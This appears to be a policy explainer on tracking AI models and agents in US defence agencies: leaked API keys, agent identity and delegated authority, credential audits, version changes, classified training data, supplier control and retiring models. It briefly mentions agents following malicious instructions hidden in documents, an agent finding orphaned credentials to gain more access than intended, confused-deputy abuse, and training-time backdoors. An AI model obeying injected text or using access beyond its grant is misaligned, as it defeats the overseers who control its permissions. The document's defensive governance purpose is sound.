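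An earlier xAI key was exposed for much longer. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, warned the person who had posted it, but KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later. It gave access to at least 60 models, some of which appeared to be fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity described the person who leaked it as a technical employee of xAI in May and as a DOGE employee in July, so it is unclear whether he worked for the government at the time of the leak.

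GitGuardian says its March warning was one of hundreds of emails it was sending to developers, and that it didn't look into the leak further at the time. It alerted xAI's security team only after Caturegli had drawn public attention to the key. A warning is of little use if it reaches only the person who made the mistake, so the credential record should name someone who can revoke the key at any hour.

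A GitGuardian executive said an attacker could use such a key to tweak a model. That would take more than the query access described in these reports, but query access alone can expose secrets from a model's training data. An agency that fine-tunes a model on secret reports should protect query access to it about as carefully as the reports themselves.

Government bodies have leaked other credentials in the same way. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a CISA contractor had exposed credentials for several highly privileged accounts on Amazon's government cloud in a public GitHub archive.

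### Agents that borrow a person's account

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's account. The user gives the agent a password, or runs it on a computer where they are already logged in. NIST describes this as common. The agent can then reach everything the user can, including systems unrelated to its task.

It also spoils the audit trail. Suppose somebody reads 400 stock records at 2.14 in the morning, and the trail leads to a Sergeant Reyes, who has been using a stock agent. The entries in the database log depend on how the agent got its access.

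| Arrangement | Line in the log | What an investigator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows Reyes's account | "Reyes read 400 records" | Neither Reyes nor the agent can be ruled out |
| The agent has its own identity | "Stock agent 7 read 400 records" | The agent did it, for an unknown user |
| The agent has its own identity and authority delegated by Reyes | "Stock agent 7, acting for Reyes, read 400 records" | The agent did it while working for Reyes |

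If an agent uses Reyes's account, the agency can't shut out the agent without shutting out Reyes too. If Reyes changes jobs and the agency closes the account, the agent stops working, and other people who depend on it may not know why. A contractor's personal Claude agent reportedly had administrative access to a Pentagon system, though the contractor's employer disputes this. If the report is correct, the agent was using the contractor's account, and the system's logs would probably have shown only the contractor's name.

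Giving the agent its own identity but no link to a user creates a different problem. If the agent can read purchasing records, a mechanic who isn't allowed to see them might get them by asking the agent. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack. Delegation can prevent it if the database allows only what both the agent and the user are allowed to do. Suppose Reyes is allowed to read supply and personnel records, and the agent is allowed to read supply and purchasing records. When the agent works for Reyes, it should get only supply records.

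Even a well-kept log doesn't prove that Reyes wanted those 400 records. Reyes may have asked about a single bolt, and the agent may have searched for the answer in a strange way or followed malicious instructions hidden in a document. So the log should record the user's request alongside the agent's actions.

Asking Reyes to approve each step would not reliably solve this, because people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "allow". It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, and to control the rest through the scope of the credential.

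### Binding rules and drafts

The Pentagon's own instructions on certificates and on authentication, both reissued in 2023, are binding on its organisations. They cover software and devices as well as people, but they predate the present wave of agents. Under *zero trust*, a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. The department's 2022 zero trust strategy gave Pentagon organisations until the end of fiscal year 2027 to reach a first set of targets. An agent on a secret network should then have to identify itself to each database it uses, although one that borrows Reyes's account would pass the check as Reyes.

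NIST has produced most of the recent public work on agents. Its guidelines apply to classified networks and other national security systems only if the officials who set policy for those systems, such as those on the Committee on National Security Systems, adopt them.

The most settled NIST document is *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, which NIST (2026) issued in final form on 15 September, so sources that call it a draft are out of date. It covers the protection of signing keys, the life of tokens, revocation and logging. Help Net Security reports that it makes cloud providers responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, while customers manage access policies and review permissions. Providers and customers have to work together to revoke access after a theft, so an agency that uses a hosted model should put the supplier's emergency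 contact in the credential record.

The document is mainly about tokens signed with linked keys. Ordinary API keys usually don't work that way, so the kind of credential in the xAI leaks is largely outside its scope.

NIST's work on agents is at a much earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as which facts an agent's identity must include, how organisations should issue and revoke its keys, and how it can prove that it is acting for a particular person. They propose building on existing standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to issue tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own identities. They also propose using SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across several systems and could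 help an agency revoke all of an agent's access at once. The project would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

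The principles appeared in a blog post, so an agency can write them into its contracts but can't cite them as a requirement. A practice guide with worked examples is due to follow. In November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed a draft project description as future work.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises separate guidance on AI incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October. He objects that it leaves identities and API tokens out of what organisations should monitor, and he urges them to keep an inventory of agents, their owners and their access. Parnes is an executive at a security company and so has an interest in the matter. But the xAI cases support him, because outsiders noticed the exposed key first in both.

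### Counting agents on GenAI.mil

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon claimed that GenAI.mil users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months (TAG24, *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*). In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) used the same phrase for the site's first six months.

The five months are misleading because Kelly announced Agent Designer, the Google tool for building agents on the site, in *Gemini for Government* (2026) on 10 March, only 52 days before the Pentagon's claim. By mid-April users had built 103,000 agents, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). To reach even 200,000 by 1 May, they would have had to build another 97,000 in about two weeks, after taking nearly five weeks to build the first 103,000. This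 is possible, but no public count confirms it.

Officials have also been imprecise about the dates. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that creating the agents took two weeks. He was speaking on 23 April, more than six weeks after Agent Designer came out.

The number of agents built is also a poor measure of how much they are used. The official quoted by Breaking Defense counted 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. The rate at that point was 180,000 sessions a week, which is fewer than two per agent and below the average since the launch. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many of the others were probably idle.

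The official who complained in September that GenAI.mil lacked connections to email and outside programs also told Vincent, "I can't build agents." Yet in July the site's task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official's account may have lacked the feature, but more likely the official and the task force meant different things by "agent". Given the complaint about connections, the official probably wanted software that could act on other systems.

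Much of what users build on the site seems to be simpler. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes assistants for single tasks, such as one that answers questions using the service's rules on dress and appearance. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises agents that can also handle tasks with several steps and use various data sources, but gives no figures on how many do so.

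An assistant that only answers questions from a dress manual takes no action through a tool, so it shouldn't count as an agent in a model inventory. Similarly, Booth and colleagues' project excludes systems that only retrieve passages for a model. An agent register could sort the systems users build by the access each one has.

| What it can do | What the register should hold |
|---|---|
| Answer from documents that users have given it | One line in an automatic list, with the creator and the date of last use |
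| Read live databases or other people's files | A full entry, with an owner, a credential and an expiry date |
| Send messages, change records or run programs | A full entry, with test results and the approval of whoever runs the affected system |

This would save a lot of work. If staff checked each full entry twice a year and each check took an hour, 103,000 entries would take 206,000 hours a year, or about 100 full-time employees. If only 1% needed a full entry, one employee could do the checks.

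The register should classify tools by what they do, since suppliers use different names for similar tools. For example, a count of agents built in Agent Designer would miss the "custom GPTs" that users build for particular tasks in ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. An agent that 2,000 people share counts as one agent. If 20 colleagues each make their own copy, those count as 20 more, because each colleague can change their copy separately.

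A harmless assistant can become an agent in a minute if its creator connects it to a database. The creator may not think to tell anyone, so the request for a credential should trigger a full inventory entry. No request is made if the creator connects the assistant through a personal account, which is another reason to forbid the practice.

### Reconciling 900 credentials

An agency can check its credential records by comparing them with the accounts and keys that work. Suppose a large agency searches its directories, certificate authorities and cloud accounts for every live credential connected with a model. It leaves out staff identity cards but includes the groups that give staff access to models. It finds 900 credentials and looks for each one in the inventory. It finds that 810 match a current entry, 55 belong to retired models and 35 match no entry.

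The 55 and the 35, together 10% of the total, are *orphan credentials*, which still work although their owner, model or purpose is gone or unrecorded. They are useful to thieves because nobody is likely to notice the activity. NIST warns that an agent trying to complete a task may also find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access than anyone meant it to have.

The 810 credentials still need some checking, since a credential can match an entry and allow far more access than the entry records. The agency should check every credential that gives access to model weights and a random sample of the rest. If eight in a sample of 100 were too broad, and the rest of the 810 were similar, about 65 would be too broad, though chance could put the number anywhere from about 30 to 120. The owners can then narrow the credentials found to be too broad without interrupting anyone's work.

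The agency should first read the logs for the 55 credentials that belong to retired models. Suppose 48 have been idle for 90 days. The agency can revoke those at once, except for any key needed to decrypt an archived copy it is keeping. The other seven are still in use, which shouldn't happen if the models are gone. Perhaps four now serve a replacement model, which needs its own credentials before the agency revokes the old ones. Two might belong to a model that is still running, so the inventory entry is wrong and somebody has to finish the retirement or reverse it. If nobody can explain the last one, the agency should block it immediately and investigate a possible theft.

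The 35 credentials that match nothing need more care, because one of them could be keeping an important system running. Staff should save the logs, then find out which machine uses each credential and what the credential gives access to. They should start with any that give access to model weights or allow changes to data. If nobody claims a credential within about ten working days, the identity team can disable it without deleting it and see whether anyone reports a problem. The team shouldn't disable a credential on a system that supports a live operation until the operation's commander agrees, and it shouldn't wait ten days if the logs show signs of an intruder.

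Some of the 35 may lead to models that the searches in the previous section missed. An unexplained account that sends thousands of short requests a day to the same server could well be using an untracked model. If 12 of the 35 belonged to such models, the agency should either add those models to the inventory with their credentials or shut the models down. Revoking the credentials alone would leave 12 unrecorded sets of weights on the network.

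The agency should also look for entries with no credentials. A deployment with no recorded query access may be unused, and the agency can consider retiring it if so. Or it may be open to everyone on the network without a login, which the agency can check most quickly by trying it from an ordinary account.

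## Recording updates, copies and reuse

An inventory entry can be wrong within a week if nobody records changes to the model or its use. A change of version, enclave or purpose creates a new deployment, so the agency should write a new entry. For other changes, it can amend the existing entry.

When a new version of a model replaces an old one, the agency should close the old entry but keep it. If a mechanic fits the wrong bolt in March and someone investigates in June, the investigator needs to know which version mechanics were consulting in March.

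### What each change requires

| Change | Record | Testing | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights from the supplier | New version record and new entry | Full | Signing official confirms that the system's authorization covers the new version |
| Fine-tuning | New version record and new entry | Full, after a check of the training data's classification | Same as for new weights |
| Compression | New version record and new entry | Full, compared with the uncompressed version | Same as for new weights |
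| New instructions | Amendment | A sample of the old test | None, unless they lift a restriction |
| New tools | Amendment, with a new line in the credential record | Tests of what the model does with the tool | Approval from the owner of the connected system; signing official decides whether the risk has changed |
| New users | Amendment | None if they do the same work | None if they are cleared for the material |
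| New enclave | New entry and new copy records | A sample, run on the new network | From the official responsible for that network |
| New purpose | New entry | Full, on the new task | Signing official decides whether the existing authorization covers it |

A new release may be a different model, even though suppliers often give it a number, such as 3.2 after 3.1, that makes it look like a small repair. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before approving the replacement for operational use, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers.

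Of all the changes, staff are most likely to treat compression as harmless, because it adds no new material. Suppose the invented agency compresses its spare-parts version and repeats the 500-question test. The original got 460 right and the compressed version gets 445. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large between the totals would appear by chance about 10% of the time. The agency can learn more by comparing the results question by question. Suppose 30 questions went from right to wrong and 15 went from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, those 45 questions should split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, so compression probably did some damage. If most of the 30 lost answers concern one type of helicopter, the owner could forbid using the compressed version for that helicopter and accept it for the rest.

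Most deployed models receive standing instructions, a text that the software sends ahead of each user's question. Changes to these instructions are easy to overlook because they leave the weights and their hash unchanged. If an administrator deletes a line telling the model to admit when it is unsure, users may get confident wrong answers. Each model's inventory entry should include the current instructions and the date of the last edit.

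New users sometimes use a model for a new purpose. If the agency opens the spare-parts assistant to 60 pilots, they are more likely to ask whether a worn part is safe to fly on, so an amendment may not be enough even if they have the same clearance as its present users. The owner should find out what the new group wants the model for before deciding that nothing else has changed.

Full tests take time that agencies may not have. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. Yet Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the leading AI company can change every month, or even every week. An agency that tested every release for months would always be running an old model. It can skip some releases, or use a short test for routine releases and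 the long test for large changes.

In NSPM-11, the White House gave agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing processes so that they could bring in new models quickly. By the same date, the Pentagon, working through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard test methods to two White House officials. Those officials review the methods before any publication, so agencies may have to wait longer for them.

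### Reusing another agency's approval

The risk that an official accepts in an authorization to operate depends on the consequences of the model's errors, which change with its purpose even if the weights stay the same. The spare-parts assistant gets about 8% of its test questions wrong. In a warehouse, that means some wrong bolts, which a mechanic will usually notice. A military pharmacy might want to use the same model to suggest substitutes for drugs that are out of stock. Nobody has tested its error rate on that task, but even if it were only 8%, the errors could kill patients.

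A supplier's name is an even weaker basis for approval. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the use of that version instead of Claude Gov, the models Anthropic makes for national security users. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. A successful test of Claude Gov at the Pentagon would not have predicted the refusals.

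Agencies still have good reason to accept some of each other's review work, which officials call reciprocity. Suppose a full review takes 400 hours, with 300 spent on the weights and the supplier and 100 on the local network, users and purpose. Ten agencies working separately would take 4,000 hours. If one agency did the first part for all of them, the total would be 300 + (10 × 100) = 1,300 hours. Delay is also risky, because staff who wait a year for an approved model may start using an unapproved one.

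The main objection is that all ten agencies would inherit anything the first one missed. A second agency could repeat the shared part independently, which would bring the total to 1,600 hours, still less than half of 4,000.

An agency should usually accept another agency's evidence about a model but decide for itself whether to use it. It can reuse tests of the weights if the hashes match, along with checks of the supplier and scans of the file for malicious code. It has to examine its own network, accounts and connected tools, and decide whether the model is good enough for its own task. The new entry should identify the reused tests and the agency that ran them, so that every agency that relied on them can be warned if somebody later finds a mistake.

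### Joint exchanges under NSPM-11

Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 would make this kind of reuse routine. It gave the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the NSA director 120 days to "initiate joint AI data and model exchanges". The exchanges must be accessible across multiple enclaves and serve tasks that national security agencies share. Another part of the memorandum directs agencies to make the AI they customise or develop available for several missions where possible.

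The deadline was 3 October, but it is unclear whether the exchanges have begun. The White House did not require agencies to announce them, and an exchange on classified networks could start without any public sign. The word "initiate" is also loose enough that officials could argue they had complied by setting up a project office.

The section doesn't specify whether an exchange should hold the weights or only a catalogue of models that agencies can request. Either would need to list each version's hash, because two agencies may give the same file different names. The exchange also has to show the classification of the weights and whether the supplier's licence allows other agencies to use them, since an agency may have bought a model for its own staff only.

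A model is hardest to track after another agency has taken it. Suppose six agencies download the spare-parts version and two of them fine-tune it. If the agency that shared it then finds bad data in its supply records, it could use a download log to warn all six. But one of the two might have passed its fine-tuned version to a seventh agency, which does not appear in the log. The exchange should therefore require each recipient to register any version it makes from a shared model and name the agencies that receive it.

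An unclassified model can usually go onto a secret network after a check for malicious code. Moving a model from a secret network to an unclassified one is harder, because an official must first be satisfied that its weights contain nothing secret. That is very hard to establish if anyone trained the model on secret material.

### Training on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Claude were already used to answer questions in classified settings, but training them on such data would be new. A US defence official, speaking on background, expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. The Pentagon did not comment on the plans before publication.

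According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays the same report, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where staff would pair a copy of a model with the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials planned to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

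These were plans under discussion, and the report does not establish that any such training took place. The "government-tuned" models that officials described to Vincent in September were on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, so they are not evidence of such training either.

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the training text better, which can store secrets in the weights. If the same passage appears many times, the model may learn to continue it almost word for word. A user could then type the first half of a sentence from a secret report and get the rest. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the report, relates a warning from Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, that a model might reveal something like an agent's name to military staff without the clearance to know it. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*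 says a leak to the public or the AI companies is unlikely because the Pentagon's systems have no internet access. That protects against accidental publication, but a user on the same network could still extract secrets, and somebody could still carry the weights out.

A document library can check whether each user may read each file. Retrieval-augmented generation keeps this protection. Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured sells such software, said in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* that the method lets analysts retrieve only what their jobs allow. No equivalent check exists for a model's weights, because what the model learned from one report is spread through the same numbers as everything else it learned.

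The agency should classify a model's weights at least as highly as the most sensitive material used to train them. Compartments restrict access further. If 900 analysts may read one compartment and 400 may read another, but only 150 may read both, then a model trained on the two together has at most 150 permitted users. Training a separate version for each compartment would serve more people, but the agency would have more versions to store and test.

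Every model derived from a classified model inherits its classification. Compressing a secret model leaves much of what it learned in place, and fine-tuning the model on unclassified manuals does not reliably remove that information. A smaller model trained on a secret model's answers can also learn secrets, even though it shares none of the weights. The descent field has to record that link, because comparing the two models' files wouldn't reveal it.

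Tests can't easily justify lowering a model's classification. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts and the model reveals nothing secret. By the statistical rule of three, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. At 10,000 prompts a day, that is up to about 30 leaks a day. The calculation assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts, but a spy would choose prompts more likely to draw out secrets.

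The contract for such training needs to settle who owns the new weights, since owning the data does not decide this. A supplier would normally expect to keep a model it had trained, but here it would have to leave every copy in the accredited data centre, including the partly trained versions that the software saves during training. Each saved version is a copy of classified weights, so the inventory needs to record its location and disposal date.

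### One model through four changes

The invented agency starts with two versions, six deployments and 18 copies. In November, the spare-parts assistant on the secret network gets read-only access to the stock database. The weights, enclave and purpose stay the same, so the owner amends the entry, adds the new account to SP-02 and tests what the assistant does with the database.

In December, the agency installs the compressed version on two ships. It writes one new version record, and two new entries because each ship's network is a separate enclave. Each ship has one working copy and one backup, which adds four copies. The compressed version now gets questions about one helicopter wrong, so both entries forbid using it for that helicopter.

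In January, engineers fine-tune the spare-parts version on secret maintenance reports. The new version replaces the older one on the secret network, with two copies on servers and one backup. The old version's three copies stay on that network for 60 days in case the new one fails. Staff on the unclassified network hear that the new version is better and ask for it, but they can't have it because the inventory lists its weights as secret.

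In February, planners want to use the same copies of the new version, on the same network, to predict which parts will fail next month. The model's score for answering questions from manuals does not show whether it can predict failures, so the agency needs a new entry and a new test. One suitable test would give the model only the records up to last June and compare its predictions with the failures that followed, leaving out any failures included in its training data.

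| Stage | Records | Versions | Deployments in use | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None changed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Database access | One entry amended | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Compressed version on two ships | One version record, two entries | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| Training on secret reports | One version record, one entry; old entry closed to use | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| Forecasting failures | One entry | 4 | 9 | 25 |

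In early March, before the 60 days are over, somebody finds bad data in the unclassified supply records that the agency used for its first fine-tuning. The compressed version and the secret version descend from the model trained on those records. Using the descent fields, staff find three versions, six deployments in use and 16 copies. A search for the first fine-tuned version's hash would find at most nine copies, three of them already out of use. It would miss both ships and the model now running on the secret network.

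### Supplier control over installed models

The agency chose all four of those changes. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 covers changes a supplier might make. It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the agencies depend on, and that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

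Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means" to achieve this. But a clause only forbids switching off a model, and a company that runs the servers can still do it and face the legal consequences later. A strict reading of the section would therefore rule out many hosted services for essential work. An agency that reads it more loosely could accept a binding promise and keep a second supplier ready.

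The memorandum also does not define a material change. The safest reading for an inventory is that any change to the weights counts, because a new hash is easy to detect and nobody can tell from the file how much the behaviour has changed. New instructions or safety filters should count if they change what the model refuses.

For each deployment, the entry should name whoever can stop the model, replace its weights or edit its instructions, and the official who approved the last change. They may belong to different organisations. In February 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, told agencies that its USAi service would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The service's operator, rather than the models' developer, cut off access.

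The records could also matter in a contract dispute. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. An agency that accused a supplier of making unapproved changes would need to show which version it had approved and when the change happened.

Much of the public evidence about a supplier's control comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, which excluded the company as a supply chain risk in March 2026. In a memorandum that month, Michael argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

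Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied in a court filing that the company had ever been able to stop Claude or change how it works during military operations, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told an appeals court it had no "kill switch" and could not see the model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

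Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these statements, but in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government did not dispute the main one, which was that Anthropic only provides the model and can't access, alter or shut it down afterwards. The company also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the feature can't intervene. The government's record described no technical means by which the company could do what Michael feared.

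Michael is partly right to worry about drift, though for a different reason. The installed weights stay the same while conditions in the world change. A model trained before a new engine enters service will give worse advice about the fleet each year, so even an unchanged model needs a date for its next test.

In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under another law. The government had dropped its claim about tampering after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that they also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers'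 questions at one agency. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case covers "any person", while the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

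The two rulings disagree more about the law than about the technology. A supplier can't change a file inside a closed enclave, but it decides what goes into the next file. Someone with access to the enclave has to install that file, so the agency can first check the signature, record the hash and run its tests. Those checks may miss behaviour that someone planted during training and that only a rare phrase triggers. But the government conceded in California that Claude is inherently no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect, so the agency should take the same precautions with every supplier.

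The findings about Claude Gov don't apply to a model that the supplier hosts, because the supplier can replace the weights overnight. The agency can use the contract to require notice of each model change, and can test the model on the same 100 questions every week. If the score has stayed between 90 and 94 for months and then drops to 78, the owner should ask the supplier what changed and suspend the model for important work until the supplier answers.

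## Retiring a model by keeping, archiving or destroying it

When an agency stops using a model, it has to decide whether to keep, archive or destroy the weights. *Keeping* a model means leaving it on a server, switched off but ready to start again. *Archiving* it means storing an encrypted copy that nobody can run without special permission. *Destroying* it means erasing every copy. An agency can combine these, for example by archiving one copy and erasing the rest. If a supplier hosts the model, the agency can influence what happens to the weights only through the contract.

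Storage is cheap enough that cost should rarely decide the matter. A 10-terabyte disk has room for about 70 copies of a 140-gigabyte model.

### Reasons to keep a model

The most common reason to keep an old version is that the new one might fail. The invented agency kept its first spare-parts version on the secret network for 60 days for this reason. But when somebody found bad data in the supply records, the old version was no help, because both versions were derived from a model trained on those records. Only Fernhill's original was unaffected. The version worth keeping is the last one made before the suspected problem, which may not be the most recent.

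Investigators may also need an old model. Suppose a helicopter makes a forced landing in April, and investigators find in the logs that a mechanic asked the assistant about one of its bolts in February. They would want to know whether the model often gives the wrong answer or gave it once by chance. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the investigators might ask the archived version the same question 200 times. If 60 of the answers name the wrong bolt, other mechanics have probably received the same advice. For a fair test, the investigators also need the standing instructions and document library as they were in February.

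A lawsuit may require the agency to preserve evidence under a *legal hold*, which overrides the usual deletion dates. The hold may cover the logs, the weights or both, so the agency's lawyers should find out what it covers before anyone erases anything.

Testers need old versions for comparison. If they later write a better test, they need to run it on both the current model and its predecessor to tell whether the current one is an improvement. An office can also keep working for a while with an installed model if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops selling to the government, provided the licence still allows it.

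### Reasons to destroy a model

Each copy of a model that an agency keeps could be stolen. Destroying the agency's copies after a theft doesn't recover the stolen one, but the agency has good reason to stop using that version, because the thief can experiment on the stolen weights in private to find questions or documents that mislead the model, then use them against the agency. The agency may need to keep one sealed copy so that investigators can work out what the thief could learn from it.

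An agency may also have to retire a model because it was trained on classified data by mistake. If somebody trains an unclassified model on a secret report, that whole version becomes secret. The agency then has to move anything investigators need to a secret network and destroy the other copies.

An agency may also want to get rid of a model with a known fault. The supplier usually trains a replacement instead of repairing the model, so the old copies remain faulty, and an administrator could restart one by mistake. An encrypted archive makes this much less likely.

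The reasons for destroying a model often conflict with the reasons for keeping it. Keeping one sealed copy will usually meet the needs of investigators and testers, while leaving much less for a thief or a careless administrator to find.

### Federal records law

US agencies must preserve records of their work and may destroy them only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how these rules apply to AI. The guidance dates from 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

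Whether material from an AI system is a federal record depends on what staff do with it. If a mechanic asks the spare-parts assistant a question and ignores the answer, the exchange is probably not a record, but the answer probably is one if the mechanic saves it in a maintenance file and orders a part because of it. A log left in the system is not necessarily a record, but it becomes one if a security officer copies it for use in an investigation.

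Agencies can destroy many AI records fairly soon. An agency may destroy a record that it needs for less than 180 days once the need has passed, unless a financial or legal obligation requires the record. It may also destroy material used only to prepare a later record once that record exists.

The U.S. Army (2025) seems to expect more of its own units. It tells the owners of AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, and to ensure that all user interactions, including prompts, are properly identified. An Army office may therefore have to manage prompts that the National Archives would regard as personal notes. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* leaves more to agencies' judgement, asking them to weigh the risks when they choose which outputs and prompts to retain, before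 they authorise any destruction.

When a supplier hosts a model, information that stays on its platform doesn't necessarily count as "received" by the agency under the American guidance, so some of it could disappear when the service closes without anyone breaking records law. An agency has to export any logs it will want before then.

The National Archives thinks that models written by or for an agency are likely to be records, and that unmodified commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT are not. Fernhill's original is therefore probably not a record, but the fine-tuned version could be, because commercial software becomes a record if the agency modifies it so much that "the coding is unique". Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the code, and the guidance does not mention weights, so lawyers could argue either way.

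It's safer to treat a fine-tuned version as a record, because the agency made it for its own work and may have the only copies. It can still destroy most of these copies, since the law doesn't count duplicates kept only for convenience as records. The agency should archive one copy until its records officer finds a schedule that applies. The National Archives has a general schedule for software that agencies develop themselves, including algorithms, and that schedule may cover fine-tuned weights.

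Copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be records too, but the general schedules don't cover data kept solely for training. The National Archives is considering adding such data. Until it does, an agency needs approval for its own schedule. The invented agency could therefore be allowed to destroy its faulty model but not the faulty data that caused the problem.

### Who may keep the weights when a contract ends

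The General Services Administration (GSA) has published the most useful contract terms. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026, after two public drafts. The clause covers only GSA's own procurements, so a Pentagon office that buys directly from a supplier needs its own terms.

According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the government owns its data and any "custom developments" made specifically for it under the clause, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted changes made to a model by fine-tuning as custom developments. Under that definition, the invented agency would own its changes, but they would be useless without the underlying model, which Fernhill would own.

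The March draft licensed the government to use the AI system only for the duration of the contract and did not address keeping a sealed copy that nobody runs. An agency that wants to archive a supplier's weights for investigators should therefore get permission in the contract. The agency can't count on obtaining a hosted model's weights. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the June draft excused contractors from disclosing them.

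Suppliers must delete or destroy government data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer tells them otherwise. Both drafts extended this duty to custom developments, including backups, and required suppliers to certify the deletion in writing. Under terms like these, an agency could lose a fine-tuned model that it wants to keep. If the supplier hosts the model, it should delete it unless the agency gives written instructions to keep it before the contract ends.

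The duty may not cover all of a supplier's logs. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of the model's outputs. Other parts of the clause may protect some of this information, but an agency that wants the logs deleted should name them in the contract.

Suppliers objected that they could not carry out such complete deletion. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, pointed out that cloud companies keep backups for fixed periods and that contractors can't always have them erased early. Some contractors would also be under legal holds. The coalition wanted to replace the absolute duty to delete with "commercially reasonable efforts", let backups expire on their normal schedule, and allow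 contractors to keep what the law required if they told the contracting officer why.

The point about backups is fair and also applies to agencies. The invented agency's contract ends on 30 September 2027, and it must delete all versions within 60 days, by 29 November. If its system keeps every backup for 90 days, one made on the last day of the contract would survive until 29 December, a month past the deadline. To comply, the agency would have to stop backing up the weights after 31 August. But "commercially reasonable efforts" would leave an agency unsure whether any copies remained. A better clause would require a list of the remaining backups and their expiry dates.

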